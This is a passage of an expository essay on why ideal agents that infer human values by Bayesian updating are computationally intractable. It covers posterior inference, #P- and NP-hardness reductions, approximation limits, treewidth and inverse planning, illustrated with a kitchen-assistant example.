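# The computational intractability of ideal agents that infer human values and act on them

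## The ideal agent and how computational hardness is measured

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on what people want, several proposals describe the same idealized agent. It starts with a probability distribution over what a person might value, rather than a fixed goal. It updates that distribution by Bayes' rule as it watches the person behave, then acts to maximize expected value under the updated distribution. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, can measure how hard each step is to compute, and by this measure the agent is intractable in its general form.

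Let θ, the value parameter, stand for the unknown quantity that fixes what the person wants, and Θ for the set of values it could take. Let D be the behaviour that the agent has observed. The function R(s, a; θ) gives the reward for taking action a in state s when θ describes the person's wants. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far. The ideal agent follows the policy

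$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}P(\theta\mid D)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\;\Big|\;\pi,\theta\Big]$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. It is easiest to read from the inside out. Take a policy, work out the total reward it would earn if a particular θ were the true one, weight that total by the probability of θ, add up over all of Θ, and keep the policy with the largest sum.

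The formula contains three computations. One is the likelihood, P(D | θ), which is the probability that a person with a given θ would have behaved as observed. To compute it, the agent needs a model of how people's wants lead to actions, and the model usually assumes that people plan, well or badly. Inferring goals from actions on that assumption is called inverse planning, and it makes the person's planning problem part of the agent's own.

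Another is the posterior, the distribution over θ once the agent has taken the behaviour into account:

$$P(\theta\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'\in\Theta}P(D\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The numerator is easy to compute once the likelihood is known, but the denominator sums over every member of Θ, which makes it difficult to compute when Θ is large.

The remaining step is planning, the maximization over π. The agent chooses among whole policies rather than single actions, so each candidate must specify how to act on everything the agent might see later, including whatever it learns about θ.

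### Where the ideal comes from

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gives an early full statement of this kind of agent. Dewey wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes a reward signal. He objected that such an agent pursues the signal itself, regardless of what its designers meant the signal to represent. Dewey's value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability given the history of the agent's interaction with the world. For every action, it scores each possible future by the average of the utility functions, weighted by how probable each function would be if that future came about. It then averages these scores, weighted by the probability of each future. Dewey's utility functions score complete histories, whereas the formula above adds up rewards step by step, but the structure is the same.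 The designers still have to specify what counts as evidence about the utility function. In the formula, the likelihood specifies this.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the idea its best-known form in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as three principles for beneficial machines. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences; it is uncertain at first what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. These principles correspond fairly closely to the formula's reward R, sum over Θ and data D, respectively.

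Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already formalized this idea as an assistance game, a cooperative game in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this ideal, giving its robot a Bayesian posterior over candidate goals that the robot updates after each human action it sees. In such a game, the likelihood depends on the person's whole policy, which the person may choose with the robot in mind, so accounting for how the two adapt to each other requires further computation.

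### An assistant in a kitchen

Suppose an assistant works in a kitchen beside a person who wants an omelette, pancakes or soup but does not say which. The assistant starts by treating the three as equally likely. The person then takes eggs from the fridge. Suppose the probability of doing this first is 0.8 for someone who wants an omelette, 0.4 for pancakes and 0.05 for soup. Because the starting probabilities are equal, Bayes' rule divides each of these numbers by their sum, 1.25, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.64 for an omelette, 0.32 for pancakes and 0.04 for soup.

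The assistant can now heat the frying pan, fetch the flour, or put water on to boil. It can also ask the person a question, which uses one unit of their patience, and then act on the answer.

| Action | Omelette (0.64) | Pancakes (0.32) | Soup (0.04) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the pan | 5 | 3 | −2 | 4.08 |
| Fetch the flour | −1 | 8 | −1 | 1.88 |
| Boil water | −1 | −1 | 6 | −0.72 |
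| Ask, then act | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5.00 |

An assistant that simply acted on the most probable dish would heat the pan. The ideal agent asks first, even though nobody programmed it to value questions, because the formula compares policies and "ask, then act on the answer" has the highest expected reward.

If the assistant knew the dish, its problem would be a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The agent sees the full state, which includes everything about the past that affects what happens next. In the kitchen, the state would be what is on the counter and the stove.

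The dish, however, is hidden, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state and gets only observations that depend on it. An optimal policy depends on the belief state, the agent's probability distribution over the hidden states, which contains everything from the past that is relevant to future reward. If two different mornings in the kitchen lead to the same belief, with the same things on the counter, the same next action is optimal in both. Since θ is the only hidden quantity, the belief is just the posterior (0.64, 0.32, 0.04), and a truthful answer to the question changes it to certainty in one of the three dishes. Planning in a POMDP means planning over such changes in belief, and even with three dishes the possible beliefs form a continuum.

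The kitchen example also has a difficulty unrelated to computing. Suppose there is a fourth possible dish, a frittata, and the person would take exactly the same actions, with the same probabilities, to make it as to make an omelette. The two dishes then have equal likelihoods for any D, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their prior probabilities. Neither a faster computer nor more observation would help the assistant tell them apart. It would need another kind of evidence, such as an answer to its question.

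### Growth, the worst case and reductions

The calculation for three dishes can be done by hand, but complexity theory studies how the amount of computation grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and in exponential time if that number grows like 2ⁿ. By convention, theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

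Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compared the time needed for n² and 2ⁿ steps at a speed that works out to 100,000 steps a second. For an input of size 20, n² steps take 4 milliseconds and 2ⁿ steps take 10.5 seconds. At size 50, the times are 25 milliseconds and 130,312 days, and at size 100, they are a tenth of a second and 4 × 10¹⁷ years. Faster hardware barely helps with 2ⁿ steps, because a machine a thousand times faster can handle an input only about ten units larger in the same time.

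Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, gets the same effect from a salad bar where taste depends on the combination and not on each ingredient separately. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, or 34 years of tasting at one a second. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years for the last of these, which is a slip; it takes about 90 ingredients to get there.)

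These are worst-case measures. The running time at size n is the longest the algorithm takes on any input of that size, so a problem counts as hard when every fast algorithm fails on some input, even if most inputs are easy. A hardness theorem about kitchen assistants therefore applies to the full set of kitchens the model allows, and doesn't establish whether any particular kitchen is difficult. Whether a good approximate answer can be computed quickly is also a separate question that requires its own theorem. Researchers disagree about how much worst-case results should worry a designer.

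Theorists usually prove hardness by reduction. To show that problem B is at least as hard as problem A, they give a fast procedure that rewrites any instance of A as an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then yield a fast algorithm for A. Rewriting B as A would show only that B is no harder than A.

Hardness proofs usually start from a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses over yes-or-no variables, each clause containing three conditions, and the question is whether some setting of the variables meets at least one condition in every clause. In a cooking version of the problem, each variable becomes an ingredient that is either used or left out. Each clause becomes a dinner guest with three wishes, such as garlic in, cream out and chilli out, who is satisfied if the dish grants at least one of them. A dish that satisfies every guest exists exactly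 when the original list has a solution, and the conversion takes little longer than reading the list. An assistant that could always find the best dish could therefore also solve 3-SAT.

Every problem in the class NP reduces to 3-SAT, so the assistant's problem is at least as hard as any of them. The assistant in this example knows precisely what everybody wants, so the difficulty comes from planning alone.

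### The classes in order

Complexity classes group problems by the resources needed to solve them. The following classes matter for the ideal agent, ordered roughly from easy to impossible.

| Class | What belongs to it | A kitchen version |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no questions that an algorithm answers in polynomial time | Does this dish content every guest? |
| NP | Questions where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Does any dish content every guest? |
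| #P | Counting the solutions of an NP problem | How many dishes content every guest? |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time | A cook and a rival take turns deciding ingredients. Can the cook content every guest whatever the rival does? |
| NEXP | Questions where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time | Two cooks each see half the kitchen and cannot talk. Is there a pair of policies that reaches a given expected reward? |
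| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm solves | Will this program for a kitchen robot ever stop running? |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The terms "hard" and "complete" apply to the other classes in the same way. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an everyday example of an NP problem in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

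Each class in the table down to NEXP is provably at least as powerful as the ones above it. Counting the solutions to a problem also shows whether any exist, so #P is at least as hard as NP. Polynomial memory is enough for counting, because a machine can check candidates one at a time, reusing the same memory and keeping a running total. A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, so it either finishes in exponential time or repeats itself forever. PSPACE is therefore inside exponential time, which in turn is inside NEXP. The problem facing the cooks who cannot talk is a case of planning for a team whose members have private observations, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a proof from 2000 that this general problem is NEXP-complete.

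Only some of these classes have been proved to differ. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems, which implies that some problems solvable in exponential time are not in P. A later version of the theorem separates NP from NEXP, so NEXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. In the sequence P, NP, PSPACE and exponential time, at least two neighboring classes must differ because the first and last do, but nobody has proved which. When a theorem classes part of the ideal agent as NP-hard, #P-hard or PSPACE-hard, the conclusion that no fast algorithm exists therefore assumes that P differs from the class in question.

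Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote about not expecting to live to see a proof "by man or machine". A week earlier, Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, had written that a proof felt near for the first time.

Aaronson's mood changed after Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, on 23 November 2026. The proofs show that circuits built only from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that is #P-complete to compute. As Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the proven bounds are less than exponential. Ordinary computers can also do more with their inputs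 than add and multiply, so, as Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), nobody yet knows whether polynomial time suffices for the functions in #P.

Undecidability does not depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Alan Turing's 1936 argument concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. If some algorithm always answered correctly, one could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer is wrong, so no such algorithm exists. The argument sets no limit on time or memory, so it would hold even if P equaled NP.

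The common explanation of "NP-hard" as "takes exponential time" is now out of date. The exponential time hypothesis made that explanation precise for 3-SAT. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis in plain terms as the claim that the worst-case time for satisfiability problems is exponential in the number of variables. Both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n, and which also counts the solutions. Many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential, so 3-SAT could still require more than polynomial time. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported.

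NP-hardness does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH has not made any computation faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that even the better of the algorithm's two versions just tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

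In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow distinguishes the formal conjecture from the looser idea that anything we can check efficiently we can also compute efficiently. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two classes could differ while existing software handles most of the cases people care about.

### Ten dishes or 2¹⁰⁰ tastes

Running time is a function of the size of the input, so the definition of a problem depends on how its input is encoded. Complexity theorists ask for a reasonable encoding, which in Stenseke's account means, among other things, that it contains no irrelevant information. Zeppi and Blokpoel, who study how people infer each other's goals, measure the input by the size of the Bayesian network that represents the observer's knowledge. A Bayesian network describes a joint probability distribution compactly, as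 a graph of variables in which each variable has a small table of its probabilities for every setting of the variables it directly depends on.

Suppose the designer gives the kitchen assistant a list of ten dishes, each with its prior probability and its likelihood. Bayes' rule then takes ten multiplications, nine additions and ten divisions. With a thousand dishes, it takes about a hundred times as many steps. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the list, so exact inference is computationally easy in this case.

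Suppose instead that θ describes the person's taste by 100 yes-or-no traits, such as whether they like garlic, avoid meat or mind a mess. Θ now has 2¹⁰⁰ members, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and reading through a list of them at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. If each trait depends directly on at most three others, however, a Bayesian network can describe the whole prior with at most eight numbers per trait, so the assistant's input is at most 800 numbers. The summation in the denominator of Bayes' rule still takes time proportional to the number of members of Θ, but that number is now exponential in the size of the description.

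A true complexity result can still mislead a reader who forgets which input it refers to. A method that runs in time polynomial in the number of members of Θ is useful to an assistant considering ten dishes but useless to one considering 2¹⁰⁰ tastes. Conversely, a proof that exact inference in Bayesian networks is intractable does not show that inference is hard for the assistant with ten dishes. The same distinction applies to states of the world. If fifty items can each be in the cupboard or on the counter, there are 2⁵⁰ states, and an MDP algorithm that is efficient in the number of states must process all of them unless it can exploit the compact description. Writing out all the states so that the algorithm counts as polynomial does not help, because writing them out takes exponential time.

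Some compact inputs are still manageable because a particular feature of them stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable when an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where k measures that feature, n is the size of the input, c is a constant and f may grow arbitrarily fast. If k is small, n can then be large. Zeppi and Blokpoel apply earlier results of this kind to inferring goals from actions, which becomes tractable if both the number of goal variables and the number of values each can take are small. Three goal variables with ten values each make 1,000 combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but thirty such variables make 10³⁰, about as many as the 100 yes-or-no traits do.

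## Computing an exact posterior over human values

For 100 yes-or-no traits, the denominator of Bayes' rule has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. A sum that long can still be easy to compute. For example, a simple formula gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ in one step. The argument against a similar shortcut for the posterior is a reduction that converts any logical formula into a small Bayesian network, in which a single probability determines how many ways there are to satisfy the formula. An algorithm that computed exact posteriors quickly would therefore solve every counting problem in #P quickly.

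### Reading a count off a probability

Suppose a model of a person has three traits, each a yes-or-no component of their values: liking garlic (G), avoiding meat (A) and minding a mess (M). In this model, the person makes a certain lentil stew exactly when they like garlic or avoid meat, and do not mind a mess. In logical notation,

$$\varphi=(G\lor A)\land\lnot M$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each way of filling in the three traits is a possible value system. There are eight of these, and the counting problem is to find how many of them make φ true.

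Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, and Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, build the network in the same way for a slightly different formula:

1. Each trait becomes a variable with no parents that is true with probability ½. All eight value systems then have a prior probability of ⅛.
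2. Each connective becomes a variable whose parents are the things it connects, and its probability table copies its truth table. The variable for "G or A", for example, is true with probability 1 when either parent is true and with probability 0 when neither is.
3. The variable for the outermost connective, here the "and", represents the behaviour. It is true when the person makes the stew.

Three value systems lead to the stew. Two belong to garlic lovers, one who avoids meat and one who eats it, and the third belongs to someone who avoids meat and dislikes garlic. None of the three minds a mess. The probability of the stew is therefore 3 × ⅛ = ⅜, and multiplying by the number of value systems gives back the count, 3. For a formula with n variables, if #φ stands for the number of settings that satisfy it and D for the behaviour,

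$$P(D)=\frac{\#\varphi}{2^{n}}$$

This P(D) is the denominator of Bayes' rule. The network has one variable for each trait and each connective, and each table has at most four rows, so writing the network down takes little longer than reading the formula.

Even if an assistant needs only the posterior probability of one trait, computing it is no easier than computing P(D). To see why, suppose the model has a fourth trait T, a sweet tooth. People with a sweet tooth make the stew under the old rule, while people without one make it only if the other three traits are all true. Once the assistant sees the stew, four equally probable value systems remain, three with a sweet tooth and one without, so the posterior odds of a sweet tooth are 3 to 1. For any formula φ, the same construction gives odds of #φ to 1, so computing the posterior also gives #φ.

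The prior in this example is simple, since the traits are independent coin flips. The difficulty arises because observing the person's behaviour makes the traits dependent on each other. Under the original three-trait rule, seeing the stew raises the probability that the person likes garlic from ½ to ⅔. If the assistant then learns that the person avoids meat, the probability falls back to ½, because avoiding meat already explains the stew. If it learns that the person eats meat, the probability rises to 1. With 100 traits and a complicated rule, such dependencies can exist between any of the traits, and computing an exact posterior requires accounting for all of them.

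### From NP-hard to #P-hard

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. As Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), a network can encode a satisfiability problem. P(D) is above zero exactly when some value system satisfies the formula, so anyone who can compute P(D) can also solve 3-SAT.

That argument uses only whether P(D) is zero, but the exact value of P(D) also encodes the number of solutions. Park and Darwiche credit Dan Roth's 1996 paper with the stronger result that computing a probability in a Bayesian network is #P-complete. In the 1993 conference version, *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth also proved that counting stays intractable for some formulas that are easy to satisfy. These include monotone formulas, which contain no "not", such as "garlic or chilli, and chilli or cream". A person who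 likes everything satisfies any such formula, so finding one solution is easy, yet counting them all is still #P-hard in general. Similarly, an assistant could easily find one value system that explains everything it has seen of a person, but have no feasible way to compute how probable that value system is compared with all the others.

Exact inference remains hard even though people are less predictable than the tables in the reduction, which contain only zeros and ones. Kwisthout notes that computing a probability exactly is hard even when every table entry is arbitrarily close to ½, so that each variable is nearly a coin flip whatever values its parents take. The problem in this case is PP-hard. PP is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P, and a typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all settings satisfy a formula. Noise does make estimating the probability easier when there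 are few observations.

### Settling for an estimate

The accuracy of an estimate is usually measured by its absolute or relative error. An estimate of a probability p has absolute error at most ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε, and relative error at most ε if it lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). If the probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but doesn't meet any bound on relative error. It also matters whether the target is a prior probability, such as the chance that a random person makes the stew, or a conditional one, such as the chance that somebody who made the stew likes garlic. Kwisthout collects the results for all four combinations.

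| | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | Easy by sampling | NP-hard for every ε |
| Conditional probability | NP-hard for every ε below ½ | NP-hard for every ε |

In the easy case, the assistant can estimate the probability by simulation. It draws the traits at random, works out whether a person with those traits would make the stew, repeats this many times and reports the fraction of stews. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays, 50,000 draws keep the error within 0.01 at least 95% of the time, whether there are three traits or a hundred. This is consistent with #P-hardness, because recovering the exact count for 100 traits would require an error below 2⁻¹⁰¹, and with this method, halving the error takes four times as many draws.

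Estimating probabilities to within a guaranteed relative error is intractable even for prior probabilities. Such an estimate must be zero when the true probability is zero and positive otherwise, so computing it would determine whether the formula has a solution.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities to within a fixed absolute error below ½ is also NP-hard. The sweet tooth example shows why. We can add ten more traits that have no effect on people with a sweet tooth, but require people without one to have all ten before they make the stew. Each solution of φ then accounts for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 value systems with a sweet tooth, compared with a single value system without one. If φ has any solution, the posterior probability of a sweet tooth is at least 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. If φ has none, the probability is 0. An estimate guaranteed to be within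 0.49 would distinguish these cases, and adding more traits extends the argument to error bounds even closer to ½.

An assistant that answers "½" to every such question, without looking at the evidence, is never wrong by more than ½. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed error smaller than that on all networks. According to Kwisthout, Dagum and Luby's proof shows that this holds even with only one observed variable and at most three parents for each variable. Huggins explains that a fast randomized algorithm that was right with high probability would give fast randomized algorithms for everything in NP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

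Conditioning makes sampling harder because a simple sampler has to repeat its simulation until the result matches the evidence. In rejection sampling, the assistant draws a value system, simulates the person's behaviour and discards the draw unless the simulated behaviour matches what the real person did. In the three-trait example, ⅜ of the draws are kept. Suppose instead that the assistant has watched a sequence of actions, and its model gave each one a probability of ½ given the earlier ones. After 20 actions, about one draw in a million matches them all, and after 100 actions, one in 2¹⁰⁰ does. More observation usually narrows down what the person wants, but it makes rejection sampling exponentially slower.

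Estimating the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability separately does not solve this problem. If the true values are 0.00002 and 0.00003, their ratio is ⅔, but an error of 0.01 in each leaves the ratio undetermined. Even working out how many samples to draw can be intractable. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that the number of samples a standard theorem prescribes is finite only if the target probability is above zero, and that deciding whether it is above zero is NP-hard.

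Estimation can be easier than exact computation but still hard. Roth proved that for most of the restricted kinds of formula whose solutions are intractable to count exactly, approximating the count is also intractable. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (2019) argues that if an algorithm could get the answer to any NP question in a single step, the only relaxation that would provably simplify the problem is allowing a relative error that holds with high probability. This setting matters in practice because existing software solves many NP problems of moderate size. The paper also proposes a weaker goal for programs that only compare a probability with a threshold. The program must answer correctly when the probability is above a high threshold or below a low one, and may answer either way in between. That is enough for a kitchen assistant that asks a question whenever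 it is less than roughly 80% sure of the dish.

### The single most probable value system

An assistant could search for only the value system that best explains what it has observed, instead of computing the full distribution. Whether this is easier depends on what else the model includes.

If the traits are the only unobserved variables, the task is called finding the most probable explanation. Solomon Shimony proved it NP-hard in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994). Its yes-or-no version, whether some explanation has a joint probability with the evidence above a given threshold, is NP-complete. Once every variable has a value, the joint probability is the product of one entry from each table, so a proposed explanation is easy to check and only the search is hard. As far as anyone knows, this makes the task easier than computing the probability of a single trait, which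 requires summing over all explanations.

Most realistic models also include variables that the assistant cannot observe and does not need to know, such as the person's mood or what they believe is in the fridge. The assistant then has to find the person's most probable values after averaging over these other variables. This is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) problem, and its answer can differ from the values in the most probable combination of all the variables. Suppose the posterior over a person's main concern and their mood is as follows.

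| | Relaxed | Rushed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about cost | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Cares most about taste | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The most probable complete explanation is a relaxed person who cares about cost, even though the person more probably cares about taste than about cost. Picking the most probable setting of each trait separately can also go wrong. Suppose the evidence shows that somebody likes exactly one of garlic, chilli and cream, with equal probability for each. The probability that they like any given ingredient is only ⅓, so the most probable setting for each is that they don't like it. Together, these settings describe a person who likes none of the three, which the evidence rules out.

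Park and Darwiche proved that the yes-or-no version of MAP is complete for the class NP^PP. Problems in this class combine an NP search with a PP question about each candidate. Their reduction uses the same kind of network as before but divides the formula's variables into two groups. If one group represents values and the other represents moods, the question is whether some value system would lead the person to make the stew in more than half of all moods. The assistant has to search through exponentially many value systems, and judging even one requires summing over exponentially many moods.

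MAP can stay hard even where computing a probability is easy. Park and Darwiche show this for polytrees, networks in which at most one path connects any two variables. In an example adapted from their proof, a person was in one of m equally likely situations, and the assistant doesn't know which. In each situation, the observed behaviour makes sense if the person has at least one of a few specific traits or lacks at least one of a few others. The assistant can compute the fraction of situations in which the behaviour makes sense for any proposed value system in a single pass along the traits. But finding the value system with the highest fraction is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible, which is NP-hard. Approximating the best probability on polytrees is NP-hard even within factors that grow almost exponentially with the size of the network.

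Accepting a weaker guarantee doesn't make the search tractable in general. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) reports that when variables can have three values, it is NP-hard to find an answer guaranteed to match the most probable explanation on even one variable. It is also NP-hard to find an answer guaranteed to be among the m best, for any constant m. Such an answer might not help much, because even the second most probable explanation can look nothing like the most probable one. An assistant that acts on it could be wrong about nearly everything the person wants.

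The search does become easy when one explanation dominates. *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) describes an algorithm that decides whether any complete explanation has a probability above q. Its running time is proportional to the number of variables multiplied by 2 to the power log q / log(1 − q). That factor is 2 when q is ½, about 3.8 million when q is 0.1 and about 10¹³⁸ when q is 0.01. An assistant with a long record of behaviour to explain would need a tiny q, because the algorithm compares q with the joint probability of the explanation and the evidence, and a long record has a tiny probability under any value system, including the right one.

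### Easy cases and whether human values fit them

The simplest easy case is the list of dishes. If the assistant has k candidate value systems and knows the likelihood of each new action d under each of them, it can update one action at a time:

$$P(\theta\mid D,d)\;\propto\;P(d\mid\theta,D)\,P(\theta\mid D)$$

As with the ten dishes, the time for one update grows linearly with the length of the list, and the assistant stores only one probability per candidate. A thousand candidates and 500 observed actions require half a million multiplications, which a phone can do in well under a second. Improbable evidence doesn't slow the computation, because the assistant updates every candidate's probability directly instead of waiting for a random draw to match the evidence.

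This works for an assistant choosing between destinations, recipes or household tasks. Treating every combination of traits as a candidate doesn't extend this approach to values in general. In the 2011 survey, Kwisthout describes replacing n yes-or-no variables with a single variable that has 2ⁿ values as a way to "cheat", since the input becomes exponentially large. Designers could instead list a thousand plausible value systems out of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of 100 yes-or-no traits, but the person's actual values may not be among them. A value system missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

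A large set of value systems is manageable if the traits depend on one another only locally. Suppose 100 yes-or-no traits form a chain in which each depends directly on the one before. To find the distribution of the last trait, the assistant can sum out the first trait, which leaves a table of two numbers for the second, then sum out the second, and so on. This takes 99 rounds of four multiplications instead of a sum with 2¹⁰⁰ terms. This method, called variable elimination, works on any network, but the intermediate tables become large when the network is heavily interconnected. Treewidth measures how large they must become under the best order of elimination. A chain has treewidth 1, and in a network with treewidth w the assistant must handle tables over w + 1 traits. For 100 yes-or-no traits, that means roughly 200,000 steps at treewidth 10 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at treewidth 50.

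Park and Darwiche measured widths on 100 random networks of 100 variables each, using a heuristic to choose the order. The widths ranged from 11 to 18 for computing probabilities, which is feasible. For MAP, the order has to leave the variables of interest until last. With 25 such variables, the widths ranged from 22 to 34, and the largest requires a table with 34 billion entries.

Small treewidth is sufficient for fast exact inference, and it is also necessary if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that, under this hypothesis, no algorithm handles arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time. Kwisthout proved in 2015, under the same hypothesis, that several kinds of MAP approximation also require small treewidth. The 3-SAT algorithms that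 OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 contradict the hypothesis. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022), Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout use a different conjecture to give evidence that deterministic algorithms need memory exponential in the treewidth.

Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* gives an indirect reason to think that people's own belief networks might have small treewidth. Limiting treewidth when a computer learns a network from data helps prevent overfitting, and human learning also seems to avoid overfitting. But this argument concerns the models in people's heads, and an assistant needs a model of how people's values produce their behaviour. That model could have large treewidth. Computing treewidth involves linking all the parents of each variable, so if a person's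 choice of job depends directly on 30 values, the treewidth is at least 30.

Many simple choices can together cause the same difficulty. An observed action that depends on only three traits, and rules out one combination of them, is equivalent to a clause in a 3-SAT problem, so a long record of such actions, each involving a different three traits, is a 3-SAT problem. Small treewidth therefore seems plausible for an assistant that only helps in the kitchen, where most choices involve a few tastes at a time, but much less plausible for one that has to understand how someone trades off money, family, health and work.

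Kwisthout's 2016 paper lists conditions under which random sampling gives good estimates when exact inference is intractable. One is that the evidence is not too improbable. Rejection sampling then keeps enough of its draws to estimate any posterior probability within a fixed absolute error. An assistant meets this condition after seeing one or two of a person's ordinary actions, but no longer meets it after watching that person for a month.

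Another condition excludes extreme probabilities. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, showed that approximating a conditional probability "in any sense" is NP-hard in networks whose tables contain values arbitrarily close to zero. They also gave a fast randomized algorithm for networks without such values. The relevant measure is the largest factor by which a variable's parents can change the probability of one of its values. In the kitchen, the person takes out eggs first with probability 0.8 if they want an omelette and 0.05 if they want soup, which is a factor of 16. People are erratic enough that a realistic model could keep these factors moderate. According to Kwisthout, the factors have to be bounded only for the variables the assistant observes or asks about.

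The guarantee also requires the number of observed variables to be small. Fifty observations that each favour one value system over another by a factor of up to 16 can together favour it by up to 16⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The combined evidence can then be as extreme as the probabilities that the guarantee rules out in individual tables. A short questionnaire with noisy answers would meet both requirements, but proposals for learning human values usually involve a large archive of someone's behaviour, which would contain too many observations.

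Kwisthout also lists the case where the posterior probability in question is not small, since a modest number of samples then gives a good relative estimate. However, those samples must be drawn from the posterior, which is the hard part.

Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that anyone who calls an approximation tractable should say which features of the problem have to stay small and give evidence that they do in real situations. For human values, we mostly lack such evidence. All of these conditions also assume that the likelihoods are given. Computing even one likelihood for a person who plans ahead can require solving that person's planning problem.

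## Inferring values from planned behaviour

The kitchen calculation took its likelihoods as given, but nobody has such numbers for most of what people do. Inverse planning derives them from the assumption that people choose actions that bring them closer to their goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares inferring a person's goal to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision infers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer infers the goal from the actions.

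The observer first solves the planning problem for each possible goal, which gives the probability of each action, and then applies Bayes' rule. In the usual version, a person with values θ who is in state s takes action a with probability

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

This is the Boltzmann likelihood. Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a now and planning optimally afterwards. The number β sets how reliably they pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

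Suppose a person stands in a corridor, with a fridge three steps to the right and a pantry three steps to the left. They want either fruit from the fridge or crisps from the pantry, and the assistant considers both equally likely. Each step costs one unit of reward, β is 1 and there is no discounting. The person steps right. If they want fruit, this step begins a three-step walk, so its Q is −3. A step left would have begun a five-step walk, because they would have had to come back, so its Q is −5. The probability of stepping right is therefore

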